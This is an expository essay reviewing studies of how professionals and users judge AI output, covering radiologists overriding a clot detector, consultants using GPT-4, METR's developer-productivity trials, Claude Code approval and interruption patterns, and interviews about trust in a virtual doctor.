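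Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a system that looks for blood clots in the lungs, which a large American hospital group began introducing in 2019. Their data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, some of which predate the system. When the system detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a preview of the suspicious area to the radiologist, who then writes the diagnosis.

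| Share of scans read with the AI | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI detects no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's positive findings and about 2% of its negative ones. These percentages differ mainly because about nine in ten scans are negative, so a similar gap would appear even if radiologists had no preference. They contradicted the AI almost equally often in each direction (1.7% and 1.6% of scans). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, however, take the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative findings more readily.

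Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned that the findings were usually right, or may have stopped checking them carefully. Either could produce the same drop in the rejection rate. For example, 12 of every 100 positive findings might be false, and the radiologists might at first have rejected all 12 along with 18 true ones. If they later rejected only the 12 false ones, they had learned to judge the findings perfectly. If they later rejected 12 at random, they would catch only one or two of the false ones.

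The radiologist's report can't be used to tell which explanation is right. If researchers treated it as the truth, every override would be correct by definition, and the radiologist had usually seen the AI's finding before signing. Later scans help only a little. Of 35,896 patients, 3.8% had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first reported a clot and the AI had not, both reported no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have worked. Judging by the paper's percentages, this result rests on only about 50 patients, and doctors had reasons for scanning them again.

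Radiologists also seemed to differ greatly in how often they rejected the AI's positive findings. In the second year, the median radiologist rejected few, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about 30%, and by the fifth year that figure had risen to about half. Much of this spread could be due to chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which at the AI's detection rate means about seven positive findings a year. If every radiologist had a 12% chance of rejecting each finding, about 41% of those with seven findings would reject none in a year, and about 4% would reject three or more. More experienced radiologists were not clearly more or less likely to override the AI.

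Professionals don't always rely heavily on AI, even though some often agree with it at work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions about chest X-rays.

### Consultants and programmers

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They chose one business problem to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve the problem correctly than those without.

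The consultants could read the model's answers before using them, so this is closer to a test of error detection than of forecasting. It doesn't measure either directly, because a consultant may have suspected an error but found no better answer. The researchers picked the problem because the model failed on it, just as the photographs were picked because they fool every classifier. The result therefore shows that professionals can go wrong on such problems, but not how often they encounter them. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

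Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested a different kind of prediction in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow it. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

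| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and working with the AI hardly changed their minds. They had a good idea of which tasks would take long, though. Their forecasts of completion time correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

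These were forecasts of usefulness, which depends on more than how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a programmer correctly expects six of the AI's ten suggestions to be useless. Each good one saves her 10 minutes, and she thinks each useless one takes 3 minutes to check and discard, so she expects to save 22 minutes. If a useless suggestion really takes 10 minutes, she loses 20 minutes, even though she correctly predicted how many would be useless.

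Something like this may have happened in the trial. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. They evidently noticed many faults, but still overestimated the time they were saving. Nobody checked whether the rejected suggestions were worse than the accepted ones, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how well the programmers detected errors.

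Familiarity with a kind of task could have helped the participants forecast where the AI would be useful. The AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they already knew well, and several said that it helped most with unfamiliar work. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. Familiarity may be a valid cue to usefulness even if the AI makes as many errors on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, because an expert has less time to save.

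The 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In a larger experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both intervals include no effect (the change in task time ranges from −38% to +9% for the first group and from −15% to +9% for the second). The estimates probably understate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

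The programmers' predictions therefore determined which tasks the researchers saw. If programmers held back the tasks where they most expected AI to help, and they were right, the experiment underestimates both the AI's effect and the quality of their forecasts. TFD (2026) looked for signs of forecasting skill in the remaining tasks in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This hints that they could tell which tasks would benefit, but TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others and gave no margin of error.

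Self-reports remain much more optimistic than the measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

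METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that these staff knew about the gap between perceived and actual gains in the 2025 trial and corrected for it. Such a correction would lower their general optimism without helping them predict which pieces of work the AI will get wrong.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can observe far more people than any experiment can, but they see only what people do. In early 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent work without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

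Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users interrupting when something seems unusual. If that is right, experienced users may have learned which cues signal trouble.

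But interruptions could rise without any such learning. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, while an experienced user who has turned off these requests has to interrupt the agent to act on the same doubt. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

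An interruption is only indirect evidence that the user predicted an error. She may have remembered a missing instruction, changed her mind about the task or grown tired of waiting. If she doesn't interrupt, she may expect the agent to succeed, or she may not be watching. Even when she interrupts because she expects a mistake, researchers can't tell from the log whether the agent would have made one.

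Approval rates have the same weakness. The blog post *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's data, that users approved 97% of individual commands, and it argues that approval has become a rubber stamp. That may be right, but the figure alone can't establish it. If 3% of the commands were harmful, a perfect supervisor would also approve 97%. If only one in a thousand was harmful, users who rejected 3% were refusing many harmless commands.

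A researcher could take a random sample of interrupted and uninterrupted steps and have other programmers judge whether the agent was going wrong, without knowing which steps had been interrupted. That would give a hit rate (how often users interrupted when the agent was going wrong) and a false-alarm rate (how often they interrupted when it wasn't). The researcher would still have to ask users why they interrupted, preferably at the time.

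Studies that follow the same people over time would also help. In 2023, Steyvers and Kumar wrote that researchers knew little about how beliefs about AI change over long periods. Many people now use AI enough for such studies. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But the sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so most of these users contributed too few sessions to show whether their judgement improved.

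### What users say they look at

Interviews can uncover cues that a log doesn't record. For *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people about a "virtual doctor" that runs on a language model. They used the interviews to develop the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which applies the lens model to trust in AI. Some participants didn't trust the virtual doctor at all, some trusted it completely, and many trusted it only under certain conditions.

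These differences arose partly because people compared the virtual doctor with different benchmarks and held it to different standards. Someone who compares it with a web search may be satisfied by an answer that would disappoint someone who compares it with her family doctor. People also had naive theories (everyday beliefs about how such a system works), weighed risks against benefits, and used different strategies for finding and interpreting cues. The involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system also mattered a great deal.

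A researcher who measured only trust would mistake different standards for a disagreement about errors. Third-party testing, like a certification label, can't help anyone tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

The interviews are most useful for deciding which cues to measure. In the lens model example, a researcher who left out answer length mistook the student's reliance on it for inconsistency, and an interview might have revealed the missing cue. People's accounts of how much each cue matters are less dependable. Social judgement theory researchers test these accounts by asking a judge to divide 100 points among the cues, then comparing her answer with weights estimated by regression from her judgements. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges tend to overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones.

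Suppose the student says she gives 50 points to the chatbot's uncertainty, 40 to the difficulty of the question and 10 to the length of the answer, but her ratings imply weights of about 18, 45 and 36. She has named the wrong cue as the most important and greatly understated her use of length. Yet ratings computed from her stated weights would have a correlation of about 0.78 with ratings computed from her inferred weights, because both sets of weights rely heavily on difficulty. A researcher who compared only the ratings might conclude that she understood her own judgement quite well.

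People may know more about their judgement than they can express in points. In studies from 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people several sets of weights inferred from different judges, and many could recognise their own. This is some reason to show users their inferred weights, as in cognitive feedback, and ask whether they seem right.

People's reports of how they use AI can be wrong even about simple actions. Participants in the medical-question experiment reported reading the linked sources about twice as often as they actually opened them. Patients in an interview study may likewise say they look for references or a cautious tone but not do so consistently. To find out, a researcher would have to show them answers from the virtual doctor that vary in references and tone, record which ones they doubt, and have physicians determine which are wrong.
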